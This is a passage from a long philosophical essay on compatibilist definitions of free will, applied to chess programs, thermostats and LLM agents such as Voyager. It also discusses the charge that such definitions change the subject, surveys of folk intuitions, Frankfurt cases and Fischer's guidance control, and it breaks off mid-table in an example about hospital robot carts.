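This is a good answer to the idea that physics leaves nothing for our intentions to do. But the second counterfactual limits when List's alternatives can be open. If the intention to vote yes reliably raises her arm, she has no open alternative to raising it once she has the intention. Her alternatives can be open only earlier, while her beliefs and desires still leave more than one intention possible. The more reliably those beliefs and desires produce her intention, the more control they have and the less remains open.

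Machines meet the control condition easily. If we reverse a chess program's scores for winning and losing, it plays to lose. A thermostat's target temperature also passes both tests, because the heating would not have come on if the target had been lower than the room temperature, and it would come on in any similarly cold room. If thermostats lack free will, the reason must be something other than failing the control condition.

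### Chess computers and thermostats

McCarthy credits chess programs with a minimal kind of free will because they have SDFW, while List says we should not attribute free will to them. List admits that one can describe a chess computer as an agent that considers the legal moves and chooses the best. But one can also describe it as a system with a fixed rule that takes each position to exactly one next position. This description doesn't involve goals or options, and List thinks it explains the computer's play equally well. He says the same of the thermostat. In his view, we should attribute free will to a system only when viewing it as a choice-making agent is clearly better than not doing so.

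This is convincing for the thermostat, because we can state its whole rule in one sentence without mentioning beliefs or desires. The chess computer's rule is much harder to state, because nobody could write out a table of every position with its next move. In practice we would have to say that the computer plays whichever move scores highest by its objective function. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the objective function to state the rule, one might argue that we haven't got rid of choice. I think this concession undermines much of his case against the chess computer. We could still describe the computer without mentioning choice by listing its machine instructions, but we could do that for any program, however sophisticated.

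List says that we can attribute free will to an AI system, as we do to people, if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations are practically infeasible. But what is infeasible depends on who is explaining. McCarthy's Martians could predict a chess program's moves by following its electronics. Martians with far more computing power might do the same with a human brain, and they would then have no practical need to treat us as agents. It would be absurd if their arrival took away our free will.

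List can avoid this absurdity because he treats explanatory need only as evidence. The Martians would lack one of our reasons for believing people are agents, but people would still be agents. However, he needs to say what explanatory need is evidence of.

Control variables are a natural candidate for what free will consists in, since they don't depend on the observer. Even a Martian who could predict the committee vote from particles would have missed something if it didn't notice that many different brain states would have raised the same arm. But the chess computer also has control variables, so if free will consists in such patterns, List has no clear reason to deny it to the computer. If free will instead depends on what explainers find practical, then it depends on the explainers' limits.

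He could say that the chess computer has free will to a very small degree, since he allows that judgements of free will may come in degrees. That would bring him close to McCarthy. Or he could require particular kinds of internal structure, such as a model of the world that the system uses for many different goals. *Interrogating artificial agency* recommends something similar, arguing that we must consider both a system's architecture and its behaviour to judge whether it is an agent. The two tic-tac-toe programs show why behaviour isn't enough, since they play identically but only one looks ahead.

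List's approach has a practical advantage. When a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction, investigators want to know why it drove on *rather than* stopping. An explanation based on what the car took to be at the junction and what it was trying to do will usually help them more than a record of its computations. List argues that the demand for explainable AI therefore gives designers a reason to build systems with stable states that work like beliefs and goals. Such systems would also be better candidates for free will.

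### Language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers typically turn one into an agent by adding a memory, tools and a program that repeatedly feeds the results of its actions back to it. Building on Dennett and List, Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that such agents have "functional free will". To decide whether something has functional free will, we observe what it does and ask whether we have to assume free will to explain it.

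Martela examines two agents, Voyager and a fictitious drone called Spitenik. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes it as building up a library of skills and refining them through experiments that it sets itself. According to The Debrief, Martela found that both agents meet all three conditions, and he thinks we need to assume that the latest AI agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

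Martela considered only two systems, a Minecraft player and an invented drone, though he expects the approach to apply much more widely. The title of his own university's announcement of the study, Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, goes well beyond these two cases. An invented drone can clarify what the conditions mean, but it isn't evidence about what any existing machine can do.

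List says Martela's approach is broadly consistent with his own, but he objects to the label "functional". Martela distinguishes functional from "physical" free will, and List worries that this makes the functional kind sound inferior. For List, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with. List doesn't claim that current systems have free will, only that his conditions are the right ones to apply.

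Voyager is a better candidate than the chess program for intentional agency, because it sets itself goals and changes its plans when they fail. It is harder to say whether it has alternative possibilities. Language models usually use a pseudo-random number generator to choose each word. A description in terms of goals and beliefs leaves out the generator's state, so an agent may do different things on different runs from the same macro-state. It then meets List's formal definition of alternative possibilities. But if the operator turns this randomness off, the same text should always produce the same output. Some of those alternatives may then disappear, yet an agent's free will surely can't depend on that setting.

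**Stable beliefs.** Another doubt is whether language models believe anything. A model may answer the same question differently for different users or when the question is reworded, which suggests that its answers don't reflect a stable view. Some critics call such models "stochastic parrots" that only produce statistically likely text.

In reply, List draws on the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who point out that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text. Training that rewards only prediction could produce beliefs as a by-product, so whether a model has them is largely an empirical question. List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models had learned representations of places and dates. These representations changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt, and some individual neurons reliably encoded coordinates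 in space or time.

That is evidence against the view that models contain only word statistics. It doesn't show that they have stable goals, and a map counts as a belief in List's sense only if the system uses it to guide its actions. An agent such as Voyager is easier to test for goals and beliefs than a chatbot, because one can change the agent's information or goal and see whether its actions change accordingly.

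In 2024 many philosophers could still say that nothing was really up to a language model. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) compared such systems to a Mars rover, which doesn't decide whether to explore. They held that an agent's actions and goals must always be influenced by what it has learned and achieved as an individual, as well as by its abilities and surroundings. Language models of that time fell short, but they thought one could build an agent by combining a model with an architecture for memory and planning and modules for carrying out tasks. Agents like Voyager have some of these features.

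The philosopher Sven Nyholm made a related objection in 2018. He argued that we should see what such machines do as a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the robots do. List replies that a system can have free will during the periods when it is making choices, even if it needs a prompt to start. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

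Nyholm's description fits some newer agents less well. According to *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, agents such as Voyager and AutoGPT break a complex objective into subtasks, evaluate their own performance and revise their plans in response. AutoGPT also records its progress and issues commands on its own.

Suppose someone asks such an agent to find out why a website is slow and leaves it running overnight. She started it, but she isn't supervising its choice of what to check first or what to try when a repair fails. An employee who works only when given an assignment still chooses how to carry it out, and so would this agent.

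## The objection that the definition changes the subject

If choosing means comparing options and acting on the result, an agent repairing a slow website chooses what to try first. Someone who asked whether the agent has free will may feel cheated by this answer, because she already knew that programs compare options. She wanted to know whether, with exactly the same code, data and surroundings, the agent could have tried something else. If the whole system is deterministic, it could not have.

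The objection is that computational definitions answer a question the objector didn't ask. When people deliberate, several futures seem to branch from a single past, and which one becomes real seems to be up to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a natural picture of control, which comes from how things look to someone deliberating. If this picture is what people mean by free will, a definition that a deterministic program can meet leaves out the thing it was supposed to define, however well it describes deliberation. Calling what remains "free will" then makes the old worry seem answered.

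### Turnspits, evasions and Atlantis

Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), attacked philosophers who call an action free because its causes lie inside the agent. In that sense, he said, a projectile in flight moves freely, and so does a clock, which moves its own hands. He called this definition a "wretched subterfuge" and "petty word-jugglery". He argued that whatever a person does now follows from earlier conditions that are no longer in her power. This is still true when the causes are her own ideas and desires, because those have earlier causes too. If our freedom were only this, it would be "the freedom of a turnspit", a device that turns roasting meat by itself once somebody has wound it up.

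Kant anticipated the reply that people, unlike turnspits, act on reasons. He said it makes no difference whether the inner causes are instincts or are "conceived by reason". McCarthy drew roughly this line between an animal's reflex and a choice made by comparing consequences, so Kant would have thought it irrelevant. Kant was willing to call a being that acts on its own ideas psychologically free, but he thought morality required transcendental freedom, meaning independence from everything in nature, including one's own earlier states.

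Kant's solution was that a person as she appears in time is fully determined, but the same person as she is in herself is outside time and free. He admitted that it is very difficult to explain how both could be true of a single action. One can accept his criticism without accepting this solution.

The American philosopher William James made a similar charge about a century later. He called the compatibilists of his day "soft" determinists, because they avoided harsh words like "fatality" and claimed the word "freedom". To James this was "a quagmire of evasion". He agreed that people sometimes act without external constraint, but thought this kind of freedom raised no problem and hid "an issue of fact and not of words", namely whether anything else could have happened.

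James illustrated it with his walk home after a lecture. Suppose he takes Divinity Avenue. Then some power wipes out the last ten minutes and puts him back at the door of the hall, with everything as it was, and this time he takes Oxford Street. A determinist has to say that one of these histories was always impossible, but James pointed out that nobody comparing them could tell which one. So he would have agreed with Hadley that no test can detect indeterminism. Unlike Hadley, he thought there was still a fact about whether indeterminism is true, and that this fact mattered.

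The writer Sam Harris makes this objection to Dennett in *The Marionette's Lament* (2014). He grants that people in a determined world can plan, reason, learn and respond to incentives, but he says that Dennett has "changed the subject" by ignoring people's ordinary sense that they could have done otherwise. He imagines a world where nearly everyone believes in Atlantis, and compatibilists reassure them that it is real because it is the island of Sicily. Sicily does fit some popular beliefs about Atlantis, but it isn't an advanced civilisation that vanished under the sea, and that lost civilisation was much of the reason people cared about Atlantis.

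James chose to believe in the stronger kind of freedom, and Kant thought the moral law obliges us to assume it. Harris thinks that nobody has it and that the idea makes no sense. So both people who believe in free will and people who don't can accuse compatibilists of changing the subject.

### Too weak, off the subject, or explained away

People who say the definition changes the subject may be making any of three complaints, and an answer to one may not answer the others.

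One complaint is that the definitions are too weak. Harris says that "a line of dominoes" is free in the same way as a person who is free in Dennett's sense. This is unfair to McCarthy, since dominoes compare nothing and so lack SDFW, though a lift controller that compares two waiting times has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example against Hobbes's view that people are free when nothing stops them from doing what they want. A woman with severe hallucinations may do exactly what she wants, unobstructed, but hardly anyone would say that she acts of her own free will. The example also works against SDFW, because she has it as long as she compares the consequences of her actions, even if she is wrong about all of them.

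McCarthy can answer that he was defining a minimal kind of free will, and that others can add conditions to it. *contra sam harris on free will* defines free will as a deliberative algorithm that generates options, simulates them, evaluates them and commits to one. It adds that full agents can revise their own preferences. Its writer once decided that he would be better off if he enjoyed broccoli, so he kept eating it and telling himself how good it was, and within a couple of years he did enjoy it. A lift controller can't do this. Adding conditions is an ordinary way to repair a definition. For example, defining a bird as an animal with two legs wrongly includes people, and adding feathers to the definition fixes that.

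Adding conditions to the definition doesn't answer someone who thinks it is about the wrong thing. Kant would say that the man's wish to like broccoli had earlier causes, as did his ability to act on it. He would say the same about any further condition that a deterministic system could meet. The objection therefore doesn't depend on the lift controller being simple, and a more sophisticated program wouldn't answer it.

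But the critics' own requirement is also too weak by itself. If free will only required that several futures be possible given exactly the same past, adding a physical random-number generator to a chess program would give it free will. Kant saw this problem, and said that exempting a person's actions from natural necessity would hand him over to "blind chance". The critics want both an open future and control over which future happens. It is hard to say what that combination would be, so it is hard to say exactly what the computational definitions leave out.

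The remaining complaint is that these accounts explain away the belief in free will when they should vindicate it. McCarthy, Lloyd and Yudkowsky all try to explain why a deterministic agent would think it was free. But explaining a belief can support or undermine it. If Ann believes there is a cat in the garden because light from a cat reached her eyes, that explanation supports her belief, while explaining it by a fever would not.

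On McCarthy's account, people feel they have options because their minds really have produced several and haven't yet picked one. This supports the belief that they have options and that their action will depend on how they compare them. It doesn't support the belief that each option could happen given exactly the same past, because the explanation works equally well if only one could. So whether the account vindicates people's belief in free will or explains it away depends on what they believe.

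### What people say when asked

Dennett doubts that most people believe in the kind of free will Harris describes. He cites a 2005 study by the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues. They asked people who hadn't studied free will to imagine a supercomputer that knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Years before a man called Jeremy is born, the computer deduces that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. About three quarters of the participants said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. Most also said he acted freely in versions of the story where he saved a child or went jogging.

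Harris thinks the participants didn't understand determinism. He says that Nahmias and his colleagues repeatedly raise this worry, and he finds it more convincing than their interpretation of the data. In his view, the study mainly shows that libertarian free will seems so obvious to people that it is very hard to get them to think clearly about determinism.

Harris's own evidence is the objection he hears most often, which is that if nobody has free will, it is pointless to write books to convince anyone. He thinks this shows that people think they control their beliefs, as if being convinced by an argument were voluntary. But he concedes that these objectors are probably also confusing determinism with fatalism. Someone who thinks that arguments can't change anything in a determined world has misunderstood determinism, so her objection is weak evidence about whether she thinks free will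 is compatible with it.

In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe published experiments in which people's answers about moral responsibility depended on whether the question was abstract or about a particular person. They described two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. In Universe B, they completely cause everything except human decisions. Nearly all the participants said that our universe is more like B. Nichols and Knobe then asked some of them whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for what they do. More than four in five said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who kills his wife and children so that he can be with his secretary. About seven in ten of them said that Bill was fully responsible.

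Nichols and Knobe suggested that people's ordinary theory of responsibility is incompatibilist and that strong emotion distorts how they apply it. To test this, they compared a man who cheats on his taxes with a man who rapes a stranger. Participants were much more likely to hold the rapist responsible than the tax cheat in a deterministic universe. But a later review of such experiments found only a small effect of emotion, so something else probably explains much of the difference between people's answers to the abstract and concrete questions.

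Nahmias explains the abstract answers differently. He and Dylan Murray asked participants whether people's decisions in a deterministic universe have any effect on what they end up doing. Many who said that no one there could be free or responsible also said that decisions have no effect. Nahmias and Murray call this view "bypassing" because it treats causes as going around a person's thoughts and desires instead of through them. Determinism doesn't imply bypassing. Greedy John is determined to take the \$2 million, and his preference for money is one of the causes.

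If these participants meant that nobody is free when their decisions have no effect, compatibilists can agree with them. But Nichols and David Rose argued that participants may first judge that determinism rules out real decisions, and then conclude that decisions have no effect in Universe A because nobody there really makes any. Other researchers have found the opposite mistake among people who give compatibilist answers. Some of these people seem to assume that Jeremy might still have done something else, even though the story rules it out.

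Carstensen and colleagues found in 2025 that dualists, who think the mind is not physical, and physicalists, who think it is, both judge free will to be incompatible with determinism. If that holds up, belief in a soul outside nature is not the only reason people resist determinism, and giving up that belief doesn't turn them into compatibilists.

The experiments give some support to both sides. Many people seem to want more than a deterministic program could have, at least when they think about it in the abstract. But many similar people call particular determined agents free or responsible, so it is unlikely that everyone has a single clear concept that compatibilists have abandoned. The experiments also provide little direct evidence about McCarthy's definition. Nichols and Knobe asked about moral responsibility, and McCarthy never claimed that SDFW was enough for that. All of the stories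 were also about human beings.

Surveys can in principle settle whether a definition matches what people mean by "free will", but not whether people have free will in that sense, or whether it would be a good idea to mean something else by the term.

### A compatibilist against himself

*contra sam harris on free will* relied heavily on ordinary usage. According to the essay, someone who says "I could have made that shot" means only that she could have made it if things had been slightly different. In a 2026 follow-up on the forum LessWrong, the same writer argued against his own defence, saying that ordinary usage proves less than he had claimed. A woman may sincerely believe that she is psychic and describe her experiences that way without being psychic. Similarly, people may have a real experience of control when they deliberate and be wrong to call it free will.

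He also imagined showing a new college student photographs of the student's future. The student thinks he might start a company, move to Japan, or drop out and write a novel. The photographs show that he will stick with accounting, marry a woman named Sarah, and live contentedly in Texas with two children. He loses the feeling that anything might happen, although his future is no more determined than it was five minutes earlier. The writer concluded that this feeling comes from ignorance, and that much of what people value about having a choice may therefore be an illusion.

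Several readers objected that the student could look at the photographs and decide to live differently, in which case the photographs wouldn't show his future. The writer had allowed for this by having the experimenter wipe the student's memory afterwards. But then the student sees a life he can do nothing about, because he will forget any resolution he makes. His gloom may be a reasonable response to that, but determinism doesn't put people in that position, because what they decide normally does affect how they live.

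The point about usage is stronger, because even if everyone used "could have" in the compatibilist sense, this would show only that compatibilists had described the phrase correctly. The writer still thinks that deliberating and responding to reasons are fundamental to free will, but he is now less sure what this implies about blame.

### Replacing the concept openly

Some compatibilists accept that they are changing the concept. According to Harris, Dennett says that he is deliberately using "demystified substitutes" for popular concepts, and compares this with how the concept of the sun changed. Most people once thought of the sun as a bright thing that goes around the earth. When they learned otherwise, they didn't conclude that there was no sun. Harris replies that free will is like the illusion that the sun circles the earth, not like the sun itself, which is real.

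"Atom" once meant something that nobody could divide, and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. But chemists dropped "phlogiston", the substance that burning materials were supposed to give off, when they found that burning things combine with oxygen. Whether it makes sense to keep a word depends largely on how much of its use survives the discovery. An analogy can't show whether "free will" is more like "atom" or "phlogiston" in this respect.

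Dennett responds by asking which kinds of free will are worth wanting, a phrase he introduced in 1984. There is no point in mourning an ability that nobody could use. A person who wants her actions to depend on her reasons gains nothing from also being able to act differently when her reasons and everything else are the same. *contra sam harris on free will* replies similarly to the story about Atlantis. People use the idea of free will to distinguish choice from compulsion and to make sense of deliberation, and the compatibilist version serves both purposes, so it keeps the important parts.

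Harris dismisses talk of free will worth wanting as an evasion. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom*, Dennett says that Harris is the one avoiding something, because he hasn't explained how we should change our institutions of punishment and reward once we have given up the concept of free will. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't answer the charge, because Harris could lack a theory of punishment and still be right that Dennett has changed the subject.

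The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday idea of a fish, which covered whales, with a narrower one. Carnap thought such a replacement was reasonable when the new concept was similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allowed. The new concept doesn't have to match the old one in every case, and nobody would say that zoologists changed the subject when they stopped counting whales as fish.

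SDFW does quite well by these standards. McCarthy stated it in two short formulas, and it usefully distinguishes the look-ahead program from the table program. But it is hard to apply to neural networks, and the surveys suggest it is only partly similar to the everyday concept.

P. F. Strawson, a British philosopher and himself a compatibilist, argued against Carnap that people with a philosophical problem are usually puzzled about a concept they already have, and that giving them a new one doesn't help. Like Harris, he said that this changes the subject. The objection seems right if someone claims that the new concept solves the old problem, but it doesn't count against using the concept for something else. McCarthy needed a concept to help a robot reason about its choices, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether Kant would have accepted SDFW as free will. But McCarthy and Hayes also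 presented their account of "can" as resolving the free will problem in a deterministic universe, and that claim is open to Strawson's objection.

Manuel Vargas defends a position called revisionism, which distinguishes what our concept of free will is like now from what it should be like. Compatibilists often treat these as one question. Vargas thinks the present concept includes some incompatibilist commitments that we have little reason to think are true. He recommends dropping those commitments and keeping the valuable parts of the concept, which he thinks are mainly those that support our practices of holding each other responsible.

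The finding that most people are incompatibilists doesn't count against revisionists, because they already accept it. Because they admit that their concept is new, they can't defend it by citing ordinary usage and have to show that it serves its purpose well. McCarthy's purpose is planning and learning from mistakes, and SDFW suits it well. It is much harder to show that any revised concept can justify blame.

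### Arguing without the phrase

David Chalmers, who co-ran the 2020 survey, has proposed a way to test whether a dispute is merely about words. The two sides stop using the disputed term and see whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. Suppose two people argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Without the word "sound", they will probably agree that the tree makes the air vibrate and that nobody has an experience of hearing it, leaving them nothing to argue about.

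James had already tried something like this. He suggested dropping the word "freedom", because both sides wanted it for its pleasant associations, and talking about determinism and chance instead.

Suppose McCarthy, Kant and Harris discuss the chess program without using the phrase "free will". They can agree that the program examines the knight move and the pawn move, that its scores determine which one it plays, and that it would play the knight move every time from the same state. They can also agree that nobody should resent it for a blunder. It is hard to find a fact about the program they would still dispute, so their disagreement about whether it has free will looks almost entirely verbal. The same goes for the Blums' denial that any machine has free will.

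Disagreements about people are harder to get rid of. Without the phrase "free will", the parties can still disagree about the following questions:

- Do the past and the laws of nature leave more than one thing that a person might do next? James believed they do, and Harris thinks that any openness would only be randomness.
- If nobody has any power over the past and the laws, does it follow that nobody has any power over what they entail? Van Inwagen says yes and Slote says no.
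- What do people experience when they choose? Harris asks his listeners to think of a film and notice that titles simply appear in their minds. *contra sam harris on free will* replies that people then evaluate the titles, and can change their choice if someone gives them a reason.
- Do people ever deserve blame simply for having knowingly done wrong?

Dennett once called Harris "a compatibilist in everything but name", which suggests that their dispute is verbal. But Harris denies that anyone deserves punishment apart from its good effects, and he thinks Dennett accepts that some people might. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, Pereboom (2017) agrees with Dennett that people whose actions are causally determined could still shape and control them in robust ways. But he denies that they would have the further kind of control that he takes the debate to be about. Harris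 and Pereboom can each state their disagreement with Dennett without using the phrase "free will".

Banning one phrase may not be enough, because other words can be ambiguous in the same way. Harris and Dennett argue about an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it, with conditions exactly as they were. Dennett thinks Austin's insistence on exactly the same conditions is a mistake that has confused the whole debate. He thinks the relevant fact is that Austin holes nearly identical putts on other occasions. Harris agrees that this is the relevant fact when we assess Austin as a golfer, but says that Austin's reading of "could" has moral consequences too.

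If we ban "could" as well, they agree that Austin would miss that very putt a trillion times in a row if everything were the same, and that he usually holes putts like it. They still disagree about whether the first fact should affect how we feel about people who do wrong. The charge of changing the subject seems most justified here, because a definition of free will can't by itself decide whether someone deserves resentment, and anyone who uses the term to suggest that it does has left out the necessary argument.

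### Dissolving the question

Yudkowsky's aim is different from Dennett's. In *Dissolving the Question*, he says that philosophers have a dangerous instinct to answer whatever question someone gives them. As homework, he instead asks his readers to find out what kind of mental algorithm would produce the debate about free will. They aren't allowed to argue that people have free will, that they lack it, that it is compatible with determinism, or that the question is meaningless. The discussion group described earlier was trying to solve this problem.

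Yudkowsky thinks that proving a question meaningless doesn't stop it from feeling like a question. Someone may know everything about a falling tree's vibrations and know that nobody was there to hear it, yet still wonder whether there was *really* a sound. He suggests that the brain works a little like a network in which a central unit for "sound" is connected to units for the particular facts. The central unit may stay unsettled even when all the facts are in, and people experience this as an open question. He says the feeling goes away when they understand where it comes from.

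Yudkowsky distinguishes this from explaining why a mistake would be useful. He calls bogus the explanation that early humans who believed in free will were more optimistic and had more children, because it leaves the illusion itself unexplained. A proper explanation would describe, step by step, how the mind produces each intuition. He attempts this with his account of the planner that labels actions "reachable".

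Someone who sets out to explain why a question arises can't be faulted for not answering it. One remaining problem is that Yudkowsky's test for success is a feeling. He says that when people have really dissolved a question, nothing is left of it, and any lingering dissatisfaction is a warning that they haven't. But some illusions survive a complete explanation. For example, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal to someone who has measured them. A feeling can also disappear for bad reasons, such as boredom. Yudkowsky himself warns that people may believe they have dissolved a question when they haven't.

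The other problem is that explaining how a belief arises doesn't show whether it is true. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Physics* suggested that people may feel they have free will because they really are complicated indeterministic machines. Yudkowsky's planner would produce the same feeling in either a deterministic or an indeterministic machine, so his explanation can't rule this out. But it does remove one reason for believing in indeterminism, because people would feel this way even if determinism were true.

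In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky also takes a position on the question he had told readers not to answer. He thinks people picture themselves and physics as two rival causes of the future, so if physics determines everything, they determine nothing. But a person is part of physics, just as fingers are part of a hand, and it would be silly to ask whether the hand or the fingers picked up a cup. He calls his view "Requiredism" because he thinks choice and control, understood sensibly, require at least some determinism. People couldn't carry out plans if their thoughts had no reliable effect on their actions.

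This is a good answer to the idea that physics makes people's choices for them, but it depends heavily on what "understood sensibly" means. Kant would agree that planning needs reliable causes but deny that planning is the freedom he was asking about. So Yudkowsky avoids the charge of changing the subject when he explains where the question comes from, but his account of choice and control is as open to that charge as any other compatibilist's.

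### Revising how one chooses

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell objects to describing human choice as an algorithm at all. In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) responds to the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who argues in *Determined* that people have no free will. Mitchell says Sapolsky treats the brain as an enormous stimulus-response machine, with settings already in place before a situation arises that determine its response to the input. This would leave the person with nothing to do.

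Mitchell compares this with a "Justice Algorithm" that would calculate the right sentence for every offender from a country's constitution, laws and past cases. He thinks we need judges because no such algorithm could work: how much each consideration should count depends on all the others, and nobody could list every combination in advance. Similarly, people in a new situation have to work out what matters and how much. They "tune the algorithm" as they decide, and can also reason about their own reasons and change their minds. Over time they can shape their own characters, for example by learning self-control.

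This criticism is convincing against a machine that stores an answer for every situation, but not against the definitions in this debate, which are about procedures that compute answers. A chess program can play sensibly in a position that neither it nor its programmer has encountered, though its procedure and the position still determine its move.

A deterministic program can also change its own settings. Suppose a chess program detects, halfway through a game, that its opponent defends badly against attacks on the king, and starts giving such attacks a higher score. If its code includes a rule for making this change, its starting state and the opponent's moves determine the new scores. We could add a rule for revising that rule, and so on, and the program could still be deterministic however many rules we added. Mitchell is right that revising one's way of choosing is an important ability,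 but it isn't evidence against determinism.

He also argues that finding the best action is often computationally intractable, so people use rules of thumb and settle for something good enough. This is true of people, and most useful programs use rules of thumb for the same reason.

The rest of his case depends on noise in the brain. Mitchell says that nerve cells are noisy, so thinking could be deterministic only if the physical processes underneath it were completely deterministic, and they aren't. That inference is doubtful. A computer's transistors are noisy too, but engineers design circuits so that small fluctuations rarely change the result, and the same program almost always gives the same answer. Mitchell allows earlier in the same paper that higher-level constraints could make behaviour determinate despite the noise underneath, and whether brains have such constraints is an empirical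 question.

If they don't, people have more than one possible future, and a deterministic program lacks something they have. Mitchell still has to explain how the noise contributes to their control. He says people are involved as whole agents, not merely as places where complicated events happen. But most of what he describes people doing, such as weighing considerations and revising their aims, would be just as much their own doing if the noise made no difference.

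Mitchell accuses Sapolsky of changing the subject. Sapolsky seems to accept that people can reflect on their reasons and control what they do, so Mitchell asks what else they would need before Sapolsky would call it free will. The answer seems to be ultimate moral responsibility, and Mitchell complains that this shifts away from the narrower and better-defined question of whether people can act for their own reasons.

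## Blame, responsibility and designed agents

Like Mitchell, McCarthy separates how an agent chooses from whether it is responsible. He thinks praise and blame need extra structure, including a way of marking some actions or outcomes as good or bad. Greedy John ranks situations by how rich he is in them, and nothing in his theory marks any of them as wrong.

List treats free will as a descriptive notion and moral responsibility as a normative one. An agent with free will can bear responsibility only if it is also capable of moral cognition, or thinking about right and wrong. He thinks that great apes plausibly have free will but that non-human animals largely lack moral cognition.

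Under the old M'Naghten rule, a court could excuse a defendant who could not understand the nature and consequences of his acts. McCarthy says this is essentially his own test for free will, but the legal rule requires more. Like the woman with hallucinations, a man with schizophrenia who kills someone he imagines to be a CIA agent may well have SDFW. His excuse is that he was badly wrong about what he was doing.

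### The controller who never acts

For a long time, almost all philosophers accepted that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that this principle is false.

Frankfurt starts with a case in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. Jones does it. If the threat made him panic and forget his earlier decision, he isn't responsible. But if the threat would have been enough to move him, and he acted only on the reasons he already had, Frankfurt thinks we should judge him as if nobody had threatened him, since we excuse people who act under threat because the threat moved them, not because they had no alternative.

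One could object that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and paid the penalty. So Frankfurt changes the example:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not show his hand.
2. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind.
3. If Jones is about to decide on anything else, Black will make him decide on the action and do it, by hypnosis, a potion or direct control of his brain.
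4. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons and does it. Black never steps in.

Jones could not have done otherwise, yet it would be unreasonable to excuse him, because everything happened just as it would have without Black. Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place.

The same situation can be built with a chess program whose moves pass through a supervisor program before reaching the board. The supervisor lets the knight move through and replaces any other move with it. The chess program scores the knight move and a pawn move, then sends the knight move, so the supervisor changes nothing. Even in McCarthy and Hayes's generous sense of "can", the chess program can't get the pawn move onto the board, because no signal on its output wire would put it there. But the program still has SDFW, and its own comparison of the two moves explains the move it sent.

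Frankfurt considered replacing the old principle with a weaker one, that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it *because* he could not have done otherwise. Incompatibilists could still use this version by arguing that, under determinism, every act meets that condition. Frankfurt thought it was wrong about excuses, because someone who says "I had to do it" usually means that he didn't really want to do it. So he proposed that a person is not responsible if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Under this principle, a person whose acts are determined could still be responsible for something he really wanted to do.

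According to Cain (2014), philosophers generally regard an objection by Robert Kane and David Widerker as the most pressing difficulty for examples like this. It concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always have twitched before one kind of decision and never before the other. If the twitch guarantees the decision, something has determined it, and an incompatibilist won't grant that Jones is responsible. If the twitch is only a reliable sign, Jones can still begin to decide the other way after twitching, so he has an alternative.

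The philosopher John Martin Fischer replies without assuming that a determined Jones is responsible. He asks only whether Jones's lack of alternatives could be what excuses him. Black's readiness to step in alone leaves Jones without alternatives, and it plainly gives him no excuse. So if determinism excuses Jones, it must do so other than by removing his alternatives. Widerker and Goetz, in *Fischer against the dilemma defence*, argue that this reply fails, and *Fischer’s Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument* (2017) also disputes it. Even if Fischer is right, an incompatibilist can still say that determinism excuses people by preventing them from being the ultimate sources of their acts.

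In his 1984 paper *I Could Not Have Done Otherwise—So What?*, Dennett attacked the old principle with a more ordinary case. He said nobody could induce him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars. He would refuse because he sees too clearly what is wrong with it, not because someone like Black stands ready to stop him, and he is no less responsible for refusing. He also asked why anyone wants to know whether a wrongdoer could have done otherwise. He thought the useful question, as with Austin's putt, is about *similar* circumstances, because we usually want to know whether the person would do it again and what would prevent it.

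Dennett's refusal is admirable, though, and blame may work differently from praise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Wolf holds that people can be responsible for acting well even if they couldn't have acted otherwise, because being able to act irrationally too wouldn't make them freer. But she thinks it is unreasonable to blame someone for acting badly if they are psychologically unable to act on good reasons. On this view, greedy John would be blameless however much harm his greed did, because his preferences leave him unable to act on anything else. Wolf doesn't excuse everyone in a deterministic world, because she denies, much as List does, that physical determinism settles what is psychologically possible.

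### Varying the reasons

If responsibility doesn't depend on alternatives, it must depend on how the agent actually came to act. Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this kind in 1998. They distinguish regulative control, the power to do something or to refrain, from guidance control, which is control over what one actually does. They hold that responsibility needs only guidance control. An agent has guidance control if the mechanism that produced the action is the agent's own and responds to reasons.

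One can test for the second condition by keeping the mechanism that actually produced the action, removing any Black or supervisor standing by, and offering different reasons. The mechanism is responsive if its output changes suitably.

Suppose two robot carts carry supplies around a hospital, and each can take a short corridor (two minutes) or a long one (five minutes). The first cart adds up penalty points for each route and takes the route with fewer. Every minute adds 1 point, or 3 if the cart is carrying urgently needed blood. A wet floor in the short corridor adds 4 points, and a patient on a stretcher there adds 20. The second cart always takes the short corridor.

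| Situation | Cost of short route | Cost of long route | First cart takes | Second cart takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2 | 5 | Short | Short |
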